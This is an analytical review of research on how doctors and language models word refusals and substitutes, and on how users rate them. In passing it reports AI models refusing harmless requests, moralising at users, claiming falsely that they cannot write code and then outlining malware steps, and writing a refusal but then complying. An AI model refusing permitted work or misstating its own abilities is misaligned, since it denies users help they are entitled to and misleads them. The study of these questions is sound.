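Between May 2003 and May 2004, doctors in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester, New York, saw actors whom researchers had trained to pose as patients with particular symptoms. In many of the visits, these *standardized patients* also asked for an antidepressant. According to NEJM Clinician, 18 actors took part, all playing insured, middle-aged white women. They made the request within the first ten minutes or before the physical examination. According to I.M. Matters (2010), they asked again if the first request didn't produce a prescription.

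The doctors declined in 88 of the 199 visits that included a request. Paterniti, Fancher and colleagues (2010), in *Getting to "no"*, analysed recordings of 84 of these and sorted the refusals into three groups:

- In 53 visits (63%), the doctor drew on the patient's own perspective by asking about the background to the request, making a referral to a mental health professional, or proposing a different diagnosis.
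- In 26 visits (31%), the doctor took a biomedical approach and prescribed a sleeping aid or ordered tests.
- In 5 visits (6%), the doctor simply refused.

The actors reported significantly higher satisfaction when doctors used the patient's perspective (P = 0.001). *Media, messages, and medication*, a later article on how doctors can negotiate over drugs, describes this as showing that such strategies work better than rejecting or ignoring the request. But only five doctors rejected the request outright. Most visits in the lower-satisfaction group also included a substitute, such as the sleeping aid, so the study mainly compares some substitutes with others.

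The sleeping aid looks like the better counter-offer in some ways. It is concrete, and the patient can take it the same night, while a referral means another appointment with another stranger. If speed and convenience mattered most, the sleeping aid should have done well. It may not have because it treats a symptom and doesn't address what the patient came to talk about. Or the doctors in the first group may have asked more questions, and the actors liked being listened to, whatever the outcome. The grouping doesn't allow us to choose between these explanations.

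Another limitation is that the actors did not need the drug. They could judge whether a doctor was attentive, but they didn't go home depressed and without treatment. A real patient might care less about the doctor's manner and more about not getting the prescription.

The visits came from a randomised trial, *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, which also tested what happened when the actors asked for nothing. Minimally acceptable care for major depression meant at least one of an antidepressant, a mental health referral or a follow-up within two weeks. Among actors who played a patient with major depression, doctors offered this care to 98% of those who made a general request for medication, but to only 56% of those who made no request. Asking for a drug evidently helped doctors see that something was wrong, and a doctor who declined the drug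 could still arrange a referral.

Requests also led to prescriptions that were harder to justify. Some of the actors played a patient with adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to stress. When these actors asked for a particular brand, doctors prescribed an antidepressant in 55% of visits, compared with 10% when the actors made no request.

The actors were strangers to the doctors, which may matter as much as the wording. In *When Physicians Say No*, Magnan, Franks and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,141 real patients after visits to a family medicine clinic in California. Patients made requests at 867 visits, and at 182 of those (21%) they felt the doctor had denied, ignored or only partly fulfilled at least one. After such a denial, patients who had seen their usual doctor ranked about 12 percentile points higher in satisfaction than those who had seen someone else (plausible range 3.5 to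 21).

Magnan and colleagues suggest that these patients may trust their doctor more and feel they can ask again later if the problem persists. People who like their doctor are also more likely to keep seeing them. The study did not record whether the doctors offered an alternative to what they refused.

### Alternatives that patients resist

In most of the exchanges that went well, the alternative was specific and was offered before the person had to ask. It addressed the reason for the request and left the person little to do next. None of the studies varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. Some alternatives with several of these features still go badly.

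GPs usually recommend a fairly specific treatment for a mental health problem without the patient having to push for it. But *Exploring how patients respond to GP recommendations for mental health treatment* found that patients accepted straight away in only 24% of cases and resisted in 67%. Most of this resistance was passive, but about a quarter of the resisting patients objected openly. Some disliked medication in general or feared becoming dependent on it, some doubted that the treatment would work, and some didn't want to attend group therapy.

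These were recommendations, not counter-offers, so the patients had not necessarily asked for anything else. They do show that a more specific proposal gives patients more details to object to. A patient who would have agreed to therapy may turn down a group. But the doctor can learn from that objection what to change, and a vague offer of "support" would not have drawn it out. GPs dealt with most of the open objections quickly, by answering the concern or dropping the recommendation. In 17% of the openly resisted cases, the patient kept objecting, and the negotiation could take four minutes of a short appointment.

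*Media, messages, and medication* describes three strategies for doctors who don't want to prescribe what a patient asks for. With *substitution*, the doctor reframes the diagnosis or proposes another treatment, such as a regular exercise programme. With *contingency*, the patient tries the doctor's preferred option first and can switch to their own after an agreed time. With *availability*, the doctor promises to stay in touch, for instance by phoning on Thursday morning. The strategies differ a good deal in who has to act next. An exercise programme takes months of effort from the patient, while a phone call from the doctor takes none but doesn't treat the problem.

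A contingency plan leaves open the possibility of granting the original request later. "Not yet" does the same, which made it a troublesome refusal for the young women in Kitzinger and Frith's focus groups, but a doctor who really might prescribe later can honestly offer such a plan. In Seattle, these plans made no clear difference to parents' ratings. Mangione-Smith and colleagues point to an earlier study in which parents who received one were more satisfied, but only if they had expected antibiotics before the visit, since a possible later prescription matters little to parents who didn't want one.

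Doctors often can't tell whether a parent expects antibiotics. *Understanding the influence of parent-clinician communication on antibiotic prescribing for children*, a study of filmed consultations at six practices in southern England, found that parents rarely implied that they did, and some suggested themselves that the child had a virus. A doctor who argues against antibiotics with these parents is declining a request they never made, and may not address their actual worry.

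One strategy of the doctors who handled the antidepressant requests best was to ask why the patient wanted the drug. A chatbot could do the same before proposing a substitute. But the user has to send another message to answer, and that effort is wasted if the chatbot still refuses.

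## How language models word refusals and substitutes

Recent language models usually refuse harmful requests immediately and clearly. They typically give a moral reason and suggest an alternative. Apologies have become rare in the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Li and colleagues found this in August 2026 by analyzing nearly 2,500 refusals. They studied only the wording and didn't ask users how they felt about it.

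### Taking a refusal apart

Li and colleagues code every response in three layers. The first is whether the response complies fully, partially or not at all. Coders ignore statements in the response about whether it complies, because models sometimes write a refusal and then do the task anyway.

The second layer is the reason for the refusal. If a refusal contains several reasons, the one nearest to the words of refusal counts. "As an AI" doesn't count as a reason by itself. The ethical category includes responses that mention harm or illegality, even if they don't comment on the user.

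The third layer is the wording. A refusal is explicit if it directly negates the request ("I won't write that") and implicit if the user has to infer the refusal. It may have any of 11 other features, such as an apology, a hedge, an offer of an alternative, or the alternative itself. Two of the features involve judgement. A *negative stance* presents the request, or the intention behind it, as wrong. A *normative suggestion* proposes an alternative as the better way to behave, as in "Rather than trying to manipulate them, you should have an honest conversation."

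In one of the coded examples, a user wants code for a fake login page that captures people's passwords. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, apologises, refuses, calls the idea "unethical and likely illegal" and begins to suggest something else. The response is coded in the first two layers as non-compliance, with an ethical reason given. In the third layer it is coded as explicit, with an apology, a negative stance and a normative suggestion.

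### The requests and the coding

Li and colleagues took 132 requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, and 68 from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. An automatic classifier had labelled all 200 unsafe. They covered 14 kinds of harm, from violent crime to risky specialised advice, with at least ten requests for each. The researchers put every request to 16 models, which gave 3,200 responses. Four of the 16 were models already in the set, run again in a "reasoning" mode, where the model works through the problem before answering. Reasoning mode made little difference to the wording, so the study in effect describes 12 models, with four counted twice.

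Two of the researchers separately coded 100 responses. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), was 1.0 on the first two layers and averaged 0.95 on the third. Both had helped write the coding rules, so this shows that they understood the rules the same way, and coders new to the rules might agree less. They then settled their few disagreements and used the results to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the judge that coded the full set.

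The judge's coding matched the human coding well on actions and reasons (0.86 for both), apologies (0.93) and offered alternatives (0.92). Agreement was lower on delivered alternatives (0.61) and normative suggestions (0.59), where the two codings differed on nearly one response in five. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, identified only 6 of 20 normative suggestions and coded the other 14 as ordinary alternatives.

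The offer of "an honest explanation" to the user who wanted a lie could be taken as either, so rates for normative suggestions depend a good deal on who is reading.

### What the refusals contained

The models refused in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17%, and complied partially in 4%. In most of the rest, a company's safety filter blocked the response before any text reached the user.

Of the 2,461 written refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited company policy, 1% cited inability, and 23% gave no reason. Nine in ten refusals were explicit. Only about 3% put an explanation before the refusal, and the judge found no hedges.

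Models offered an alternative in 55% of refusals and delivered one in 39%. The same response can do both, so the two figures can't be added.

These averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Apologises | Calls the request wrong | Offers an alternative | Delivers an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 4% | 61% | 85% | 39% |
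| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 88% | 76% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | 82% | 71% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 91% | 13% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 72% | 52% | 45% |

Three older models, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, produced 390 of the 567 refusals without a reason. Among the other 13 models, only 9% of refusals lacked a reason and 84% gave an ethical one. The older models also relied on stock phrases. Of GPT-4o's refusals without a reason, 72% were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request."

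Repeating one stock refusal phrase in training seems to make language models somewhat more likely to refuse requests that only look harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment on training data in which each refusal consists of a fixed statement followed by a reason. When the researchers replaced the fixed statement with 15 different wordings, from formal to empathetic, the trained models complied with more of these requests. Training on the reason alone worked better still.

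Companies also differ in how they handle substitutes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to carry out an alternative without offering it first. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 made more offers than GPT-5 and delivered fewer alternatives, with the rate of delivery falling from 66% to 39%. The judge is unreliable on delivered alternatives, but its errors alone probably don't explain so large a fall. If the experience of GP receptionists applies here, the change is for the worse, because an offer leaves the user with more to do.

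Li and colleagues record whether a response contains some other substantive help but don't assess its quality, so a delivered alternative may not be a good one. In another coded example, a user asks for code for a Trojan horse, a malicious program disguised as a legitimate app. The model, Zephyr, replies that it can't write code, then outlines the steps a malicious developer might take. This counts as a refusal with a delivered alternative, although the stated reason is doubtful and the alternative is close to what the user wanted.

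Models provided alternatives least often when users asked about sexual or violent harm, perhaps because few harmless requests are similar to these. Refusals about self-harm were the gentlest, but about 40% of them still presented the request as wrong.

Li and colleagues repeated the work with 13 of the models and a partly different set of 262 requests, and the rates shifted by only about three percentage points on average, so the findings are fairly secure for harmful requests. They don't cover refusals of harmless requests, where a model might be more tentative, or might be just as firm and accuse the user unfairly.

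### An earlier count with harmless requests

In 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested nine models on 45 questions that look innocent, such as how to make fire without matches, and 440 that look harmful. They asked each question alone, with a harmless motive, and with a malicious one. For example, the person asking about fire might be going camping or planning to burn evidence. GPT-4o then sorted the responses into full compliance, partial compliance, direct refusal, refusal with a reason, and redirection.

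The stated motive affected the models' responses. They often complied with the innocent-looking questions when the motive was harmless, but refused in various ways when it was malicious. They refused the harmful-looking questions more often, and the motive still affected how they refused. Several models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, tended to give a reason for refusing when the user admitted to bad intentions, which few real users will do.

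Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o and its close relatives gave the most direct refusals, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to redirect. This fits the later study, in which GPT-4o almost never mentioned an alternative and the same Claude model offered one in 76% of its refusals. Zheng and colleagues also found that partial compliance was less common than the other forms of refusal, but they defined it differently from the later study, which reported a rate of 4%.

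Zheng and colleagues' count is dated, partly because newer models have replaced the nine they tested. They also assigned each response to only one of five categories, which works for "I can't answer that" but works poorly for a reply that gives a reason and then offers an alternative. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals and offered an alternative in 71%, so more than 60% must have contained both.

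### The disappearing apology

In early 2024, the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Li and colleagues examined apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. OpenAI's refusals became more judgemental as apologies fell, and the share that described the request as wrong rose from 4% for GPT-4o to 61% for GPT-5.3. Refusals from Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 were already judgemental in 2024, and the main change in its successors was that they stopped apologising.

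Nothing clearly took the apology's place. Expressions of empathy, praise or agreement did not show a lasting rise at either company.

The trend away from apologising rests on only a few models from each company, and it doesn't extend to the whole industry. Llama 3.1 never apologised in the first place, while Qwen3-32B still did so in 61% of its refusals. The smaller Qwen3-8B apologised in only 14%, so rates can differ widely even within a model family.

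OpenAI may have wanted the change. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, includes an example in which a user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting. The ideal response it gives is "I can't help with that," with no apology. GPT-5.3 also leaves out the apology, but it usually adds a moral reason and an offer of other help, which the example does not. We can't tell from one sample reply why the later models ended up this way. Li and colleagues leave open whether the change was deliberate or a side effect of training for something else.

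### How this compares with people

The closest human comparison is written refusals at work. In *Refusal Strategies in Business Communication of Native English Speakers*, Mitkova (2018) asked 118 people to write refusals to 12 requests from bosses, colleagues and others. Of all the parts that made up these refusals, 25% were reasons and 18% were apologies. Li and colleagues instead report the share of refusals that contain each part, so the percentages aren't directly comparable and the table uses Mitkova's rankings. The model rates for apologies and criticism are averages calculated from the results for each model.

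| Part of the refusal | People at work | Models declining harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The most common part in 9 of 12 situations | In 77% of refusals |
| Apology | In the top three in 11 situations | In about 22%, and 0–4% for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| Hedged wording ("It looks like I won't be able to") | In the top five in 5 situations | In none |
| Alternative, including "later" and "ask someone else" | In the top five in 7 situations | Offered in 55%, delivered in 39% |
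| Criticism of the request or the person | Never in the top five | In about 62% |

Models have kept the reason and the alternative. They have dropped the hedge and the slow approach, and some have dropped the apology.

When language models refuse, they mostly write about what is wrong with the request, whereas Mitkova's participants mostly blamed circumstances, writing that they had no cash, were busy or had hurt their back.

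The alternatives also differ. People often sent the requester elsewhere or put the task off, while most of the offers that Li and colleagues describe are of other help from the model itself. Models may offer their own help more readily than people do, which makes sense when another task is so little extra work for them.

But the people and the models were refusing very different requests. Mitkova's participants declined to lend a laptop or work late, while the models refused harmful requests, such as one for a phishing page. A person who refuses to help with a crime probably doesn't claim to have other plans. People can also be sharp when they think a request is inappropriate. When a client spilled coffee and wanted the participant to deal with it, replies included "It's your mess." A fair test would have people and models refuse the same harmful requests, which neither study did.

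#### Models can refuse more gently

When ChatGPT plays a person, it refuses much as people do. *A feasibility study for the application of AI-generated conversations in pragmatic analysis* (Chen, Li and Ye, 2024) compared short conversations that ChatGPT and students at a British university wrote for the same 74 everyday situations, 13 of which called for a refusal. Reasons made up 30% of the moves in ChatGPT's refusals and 27.6% in the students'. The students apologised a little more, and ChatGPT expressed more thanks and empathy. When the students rated the conversations, they did no better than chance at identifying ChatGPT's.

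A model can therefore write in the gentle style. It helped that the instructions described the speakers' feelings. ChatGPT was told, for example, to write as if one of them felt apologetic. Because it was writing a script, it could also invent excuses. One of its characters declines because "I have a prior commitment that I can't cancel", which would be a lie if a chatbot said it to a user.

Models do not avoid hedges in general. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) compared people and models in the same social situations. Models relied heavily on politeness that avoids imposing on the listener, which includes hedging and indirectness, even where people preferred to build rapport. The complete absence of hedges in the refusals is probably due more to safety training, or to the harmful requests, than to how models write.

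### Whether the blunt style is a fault

Li and colleagues worry that models protect their own standing as moral authorities at the user's expense, and that users may feel shamed or provoked. They acknowledge that they didn't test this.

There is a good case for at least the firmness of these refusals. "I don't think I can" invites the user to argue, which wastes their time if the model isn't going to change its answer. A long explanation before the refusal only delays the answer. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on Anthropic's document, calls being open about holding back help a good rule for people too.

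A firm refusal suits some requests better than others, though. If someone asks how to get into a locked phone, the right answer may depend on whose phone it is, and "not without knowing more" would be more accurate than a flat no. Most of the 200 requests in the study were so clearly harmful that they didn't need a conditional answer.

The apology is harder to judge. It takes two words and people expect it from each other, but GPT-4o produced the same apologetic sentence so often that it can't have conveyed much regret. And if the model is right to refuse, it's unclear what the apology is for. People who are right to refuse still apologise, usually for the disappointment rather than the decision.

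The criticism is the most doubtful part of these refusals, because a refusal can be clear without it. Askell and colleagues write that people generally see various forms of moralising as disrespectful, yet Claude Opus 4.6 presented the request as wrong in 82% of its refusals. Some of this criticism is fair, since a person who wants to steal passwords can't reasonably object to the word "illegal". But under Li and colleagues' coding rules, writing that a request "involves sexually explicit content" doesn't count as a negative stance, while writing that it is inappropriate for that reason does. Both versions tell the user why the model declined, so a model could avoid passing judgement with a small change in wording.

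## How users rate refusals with and without a substitute

In studies, people give the lowest ratings to refusals that offer neither a reason nor a substitute. Adding either one helps. How much a substitute helps is less clear, because participants in one experiment liked it and those in another gave it middling ratings. The two groups were probably rating rather different substitutes.

### Four styles of denial

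Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, seem to have run the first controlled comparison of how people react to different refusals from language models. They tested four styles of refusal, which they call "denials". The baseline was brief and gave no reason, and the others were factual, opinionated and diverting.

*Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) later adapted these styles, and its instructions to the model show roughly what the names mean. A factual denial explains that an AI lacks the ability to do the task. An opinionated denial explains why asking an AI to do it is inappropriate, and a diverting denial suggests something else to do.

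Wester and colleagues ran two studies, one on requests a model couldn't fulfil for technical reasons and one on requests its social policies restricted. Participants found the baseline denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting denial.

That doesn't mean the diverting denial ranked first. It could do well against a bare "no" just because it gives the user something to work with. The wording also varied within each style because, according to Qin and colleagues, the earlier researchers steered the model with prompts and did not fix every phrase.

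Developers have since replaced the models of early 2024. This affects a study of how readers react less than a count of what models write, but users have changed too. Someone who accepted "as an AI language model, I cannot" in 2024 may now know of another model that can do what they asked.

### Harmless questions with good and bad motives

Zheng and colleagues added the user's motive to the comparison. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a paid-study website. Each participant used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. For each chatbot, the participant chose two of five topics and saw one question on each, along with a motive to adopt, which was harmless for one question and malicious for the other. Each person received eight replies, for a total of 3,840.

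All 20 questions look innocent, including "How do vaccines work?", "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" and a request for classic jokes. Only the motive for asking could make them suspicious. GPT-4o had written five replies to each question beforehand, given only the question, not the motive.

A participant who chose vaccines and nutrition might ask about vaccines as a medical student with an assignment, and about diets as someone writing a misleading advertisement for a fad diet product. For half of the participants, the chatbot answered the harmless questions in full and refused the malicious ones. For the other half it did the reverse, so it might steer the medical student towards a safer topic and answer the advertiser in full.

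Every participant saw four full answers and four refusals, one of each kind: direct, with a reason, redirection and partial compliance. This gave 480 ratings for each kind of refusal and 1,920 for full answers. Sessions averaged 15 minutes, or under two minutes for each reply and its ten survey questions, so the ratings are first impressions.

### What a reason or a substitute adds

The table shows how much lower or higher participants rated each kind of refusal than a full answer, in points on a seven-point scale.

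| Rating | Direct refusal | Refusal with a reason | Redirection | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −3.68 | −3.08 | −2.79 | −1.42 |
| Ethical appropriateness | −2.36 | −1.45 | −1.71 | −0.62 |
| Satisfaction | −3.45 | −2.68 | −2.74 | −1.41 |
| Willingness to use it again | −2.98 | −2.19 | −2.25 | −1.21 |
| Transparency | −2.63 | −1.10 | −1.77 | −0.94 |
| Frustration | +2.85 | +2.31 | +2.27 | +1.11 |
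| Disturbance | +1.58 | +1.20 | +1.10 | +0.26 |

Full answers scored about 5.4 for helpfulness, while direct refusals scored about 1.7, close to the bottom of the scale. Compared with a direct refusal, giving a reason raised the rating by 0.6 points, redirection by 0.9, and partial compliance by 2.3. On every measure, partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did.

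Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study rated redirection slightly below a refusal with a reason, but the order depended on the measure. They found redirection about 0.3 points more helpful, 0.3 points less appropriate and 0.7 points less transparent. The differences on the other four measures were 0.1 points or less and could easily be due to chance with this number of ratings. The pattern makes sense, because a substitute gives users something they might use but doesn't explain why the model declined.

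*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that users generally prefer refusals that offer explanations and alternatives. That is true when the comparison is a bare refusal. But none of the five reply types that Zheng and colleagues defined combines a reason with a substitute, although Claude Opus 4.6 usually gives both when it refuses a harmful request. Users might rate the combination higher than either part alone. In the Seattle clinics, parents gave clearly higher ratings only when they had heard both that antibiotics wouldn't help and what to do for the symptoms.

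The choice of questions also favoured partial compliance. The medical student who asks "How do vaccines work?" loses only some detail if the answer is vague, but someone who wants a particular thing made, such as a letter to a landlord, would get much less from general remarks about letters. Nothing in the reply indicates that anything is missing, so participants had little reason to feel refused. They rated it the most transparent of the four refusals despite this omission.

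Participants saw every refusal alongside a full answer from the same chatbot, in random order. Someone who has just received a full answer may find a refusal more annoying than someone with nothing to compare it with. This probably exaggerates the drops in the table, but it shouldn't affect the ranking much because it applied to all four kinds of refusal.

Zheng and colleagues also used five reward models and GPT-4o to score the same kinds of reply. Partial compliance often came last among the refusals, and several of the models ranked direct refusal first when the user's motive was malicious. Developers who train on such scores would make their models less likely to give the refusals that participants liked best. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a participant's satisfaction doesn't show whether a vague answer is safe or honest.

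### Whether the motive mattered

Zheng and colleagues report that the participant's motive had a negligible effect on the ratings. That is true on average, but only because two effects roughly cancel out.

Zheng and colleagues conclude from a second regression that participants with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than those with harmless motives. A regression is a statistical model that estimates how much each factor changes a rating, and this one allows the effect of each kind of reply to depend on the participant's motive.

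That conclusion doesn't hold up. The regression includes the motive, the kind of reply, and whether the reply suited the motive. But the third follows automatically from the other two, since a refusal suits a malicious motive and a full answer suits a harmless one. Many different sets of coefficients therefore fit the data equally well, and no single coefficient means much. The totals for each group of participants don't have this problem. Adding up the published coefficients shows how much higher or lower participants with a malicious motive rated each kind of reply than those with a harmless one:

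| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Direct refusal | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Refusal with a reason | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Redirection | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Partial compliance | 0.0 | −0.2 |

People playing a wrongdoer rated direct refusals about one point more appropriate than people with an innocent purpose did, and were more satisfied with them. They rated full answers slightly less appropriate. Half of all replies were full answers, so the higher ratings for refusals and the lower ratings for full answers nearly cancelled out.

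Participants' reasons for asking affected how they took a refusal. Someone planning a speech full of falsehoods about vaccines can see why a chatbot might decline to help, but would still rather have the answer. Participants with malicious motives were about three points more satisfied with a full answer than with a direct refusal, and over a point more satisfied than with partial compliance.

In the totals, redirection also did better with innocent users. Among participants with a harmless motive, it beat giving a reason by about 0.4 points on helpfulness and was roughly level on satisfaction. Among those with a malicious motive, its lead on helpfulness shrank to 0.1, and it fell about 0.3 behind on satisfaction and 0.4 behind on appropriateness. A participant asking about experiments with household chemicals as a science teacher could use a pointer to classroom materials, but one asking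 as someone hoping to make something dangerous wouldn't want it. Each group has only about 240 ratings for each kind of refusal, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

All of this assumes that participants stayed in role, which Zheng and colleagues couldn't check. Most people aren't planning to mislead anyone about vaccines, so some participants may have rated the reply from their own point of view. Someone only pretending to want something harmful may also have been more forgiving of a refusal than someone who really wanted it.

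### Whether the reply matched expectations

Participants liked replies that matched their expectations about how much information the chatbot should share, and which information. The survey asked how well each reply met those expectations, and the answers predicted almost every other rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size of meeting expectations was 0.73 for satisfaction, 0.68 for helpfulness and 0.61 for willingness to use the chatbot again. The effect size of the motive was 0.02 for helpfulness and practically zero for everything else.

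This comparison doesn't show that developers should focus on expectations and ignore motives, because the study didn't treat the two in the same way. Zheng and colleagues assigned the motives, but participants reported how well the reply matched their expectations in the same survey as their satisfaction. Someone annoyed by a reply will probably mark it down on both questions, whatever they expected beforehand. For helpfulness, the effect sizes of the four factors in the analysis also add up to more than 1, so they overlap and can't be separate shares of the total.

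It is fairer to compare motive with the type of reply, because the researchers assigned both. The type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the replies. Motive alone accounted for less than 0.1%, although this is again an average over effects that cancel out. If a developer had to choose, these results favour rewording refusals over guessing motives better. But a full answer pleased people more than any refusal, so an innocent user would gain most from a model that recognised the request as harmless and answered it.

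A customer service study described by CUHK Business School gives some independent support for the role of expectations. Customers judged a service less negatively when a chatbot rejected their request than when a human employee did. The researchers link this to low expectations, since customers see chatbots as standardised and less able to cater to personal preferences. People and chatbots differ in other ways, so expectations may be only part of the explanation. If they are a large part, refusals may bother users more as models become more capable.

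People also differ in how much a reason matters to them. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment with about 600 participants that varied how often an AI refused and whether it explained itself. Participants who received explanations viewed the refusals less negatively afterwards. This benefit appeared among people with an average or high need for cognitive closure (a dislike of being left without a definite answer), but the researchers found no significant differences among people with a low need. The analysis was exploratory and concerned reasons rather than substitutes, but it suggests that average ratings can fail to show that some users hardly care how a model explains itself.

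### Writers with their own requests

Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study had to imagine wanting an answer, whereas Qin and colleagues asked 22 creative writers to each bring three requests from their own unfinished work, covering planning, drafting and revising. The writers first saw GPT-4o respond as usual. The researchers then told the model to refuse everything, and each writer read at least 18 refusals in various tones and discussed what they liked and disliked.

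Qin and colleagues studied refusals of harmless requests to see whether they could make writers think about when to use AI and when to rely on something else. One writer asked for three outlines that would connect two paragraphs into a single story. In the standard tone, GPT-4o apologised and refused, saying that providing the outlines diminishes the creative process and that an AI has no human experience to draw on. It then suggested keeping a stream-of-consciousness journal, visiting a new café or reading a short story, and listed the benefits of each.

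The writers disagreed about tone and about which reasons were convincing, but they agreed more about structure. They wanted both an explanation and an alternative, a combination the larger experiment did not include, and they wanted the alternative to be detailed. Those who valued self-reliance liked step-by-step suggestions that were "teaching you how to do it", and activities they hadn't thought of.

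The writers minded a refusal more for technical tasks, such as looking up a fact or correcting grammar, because they expected an accurate result. For creative work, many were willing to consider that their own experience might serve them better. The timing of a refusal also mattered. One writer said that a refusal at the beginning, when ideas are still unclear, could make people give up more easily. Another found a refusal merely disruptive when they already knew what they wanted to write.

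In some versions, the model asked for the writer's motivation before refusing. Writers with a fixed focus thought the question could help them understand why they were using AI. Those who wrote more freely disliked it, and one said they might not have a motivation they could put into words. This counts against having a chatbot ask why before it proposes a substitute, at least when the user is still working out their reasons.

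The alternatives in this study are poor if a substitute is meant to meet the original need. A writer who asked for outlines, for example, got a suggestion to visit a café and still had no outlines. The writers' interest in such suggestions may be largely due to how Qin and colleagues defined acceptance. They counted a refusal as accepted when the writer was willing to reflect on their use of AI, rather than when the writer was satisfied with the result. The writers also knew that the study was about refusals and had just watched the model do the task, so they lost little when it refused.

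Using participants' own requests is an improvement on assigning them, but 22 interviews aren't enough to show how large any effect is. The study also provides little evidence about other cultures. The researchers work in Guangzhou and Hong Kong, but they don't report where the writers lived. The writers were all between 20 and 33.

### Why redirection did better in one experiment

The two controlled experiments disagree less than they first seem to, because they compared different sets of responses. In the larger one, redirection scored higher than direct refusal on all seven measures, including by 0.9 points on helpfulness and 0.7 on satisfaction. Wester and colleagues compared denials only with other denials, while Zheng and colleagues also included full answers and partial compliance, which make redirection look average by comparison.

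The substitutes may also have differed. Zheng and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both borrowed their styles from the 2024 experiment, but their versions of the diverting style were quite different. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o a sample redirection in which the model declines to give specifics and says it can suggest some general resources on a safer topic, but doesn't name any. Qin and colleagues told GPT-4o to list three activities in the reply itself, with two benefits for each.

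If the original diverting denials were more like the second version, the participants who appreciated them had suggestions they could use immediately. Many of those who gave redirection middling ratings would have received only an offer, such as "I can suggest some resources". That offer would have been of little use to them, because each exchange ended after one reply and they couldn't accept it.

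This is a hypothesis. GPT-4o also had instructions not to copy the sample wording, so some of the redirections may have contained real information. The high ratings for partial compliance fit the hypothesis, since that reply gives some information immediately. But they fit other explanations equally well, because partial compliance also leaves out the refusal.

A rival explanation is that the studies used different kinds of questions. Wester and colleagues studied requests that a model couldn't fulfil or that its policies restricted, so a refusal may have seemed reasonable. Zheng and colleagues' participants asked about vaccines, inflation and balanced diets. A user who asks about balanced diets and is offered a safer topic will probably think the chatbot is broken, and even an excellent substitute might not change that impression. GPT-4o also wrote the redirections without knowing why the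 user was asking, so it could not choose a substitute that served the user's purpose.

The same label often covers both offering a substitute and delivering one, so researchers can easily miss the difference. García-Ferrero and colleagues' category "deflection with alternative" includes both. In one of their examples, the reply to the user who missed work, the model only offers to help with an honest explanation. In another, a user asks for a campaign against hiring people with disabilities, and the model declines and supplies a framework for an inclusive hiring campaign. An experiment that treated these as one kind of refusal would average users' ratings of offers with their ratings of delivered substitutes.

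A suitable experiment would keep the refusal, the reason and the substitute the same and vary only when the user receives the substitute. For the missed day of work, one group would get an offer to write a short, honest message to the boss, a second would get the message in the same reply, and a third would get only the refusal and the reason. People in the first group could accept the offer and receive the identical message. They would complete one survey before responding to the offer and another at the end. The first survey would measure the reaction to a bare offer, which is all that Zheng and colleagues' design could measure. The second would show how much the extra step lowers ratings.

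The researchers would also have to include both requests that a model has good reason to refuse and requests that it plainly should have answered. If the message scored well above the bare offer for both kinds, delivery would explain much of the difference between the two experiments. If both substitutes scored well after justified refusals and badly after unjustified ones, the choice of questions would be the better explanation.

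## Satisfaction, trust and users' next steps in longer use

In most experiments so far, participants rated prepared replies and couldn't respond to them. People who use chatbots for their own purposes can compare models and may get several refusals in a week. After each refusal, they can reword the request, argue, accept the substitute or leave.

### Refusals in head-to-head votes

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read replies from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used 49,938 of these votes, each cast after a single prompt, to study how users judge refusals.

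Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them that was 88% accurate on replies not used in training. The classifier separates *ethical refusals*, where the model declines for reasons of safety, law or decency, from *technical refusals*, where it lacks the information or ability. A reply that raises an ethical concern but still attempts the task counts as a *disclaimer*. A reply that declines and suggests an alternative still counts as a refusal, so the votes can't show whether substitutes help.

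| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

After adjusting for the models and the length of the replies, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, a technical refusal by 21, and an ethical disclaimer by only 7. Voters seem to have minded not getting an answer much more than being told of an ethical concern.

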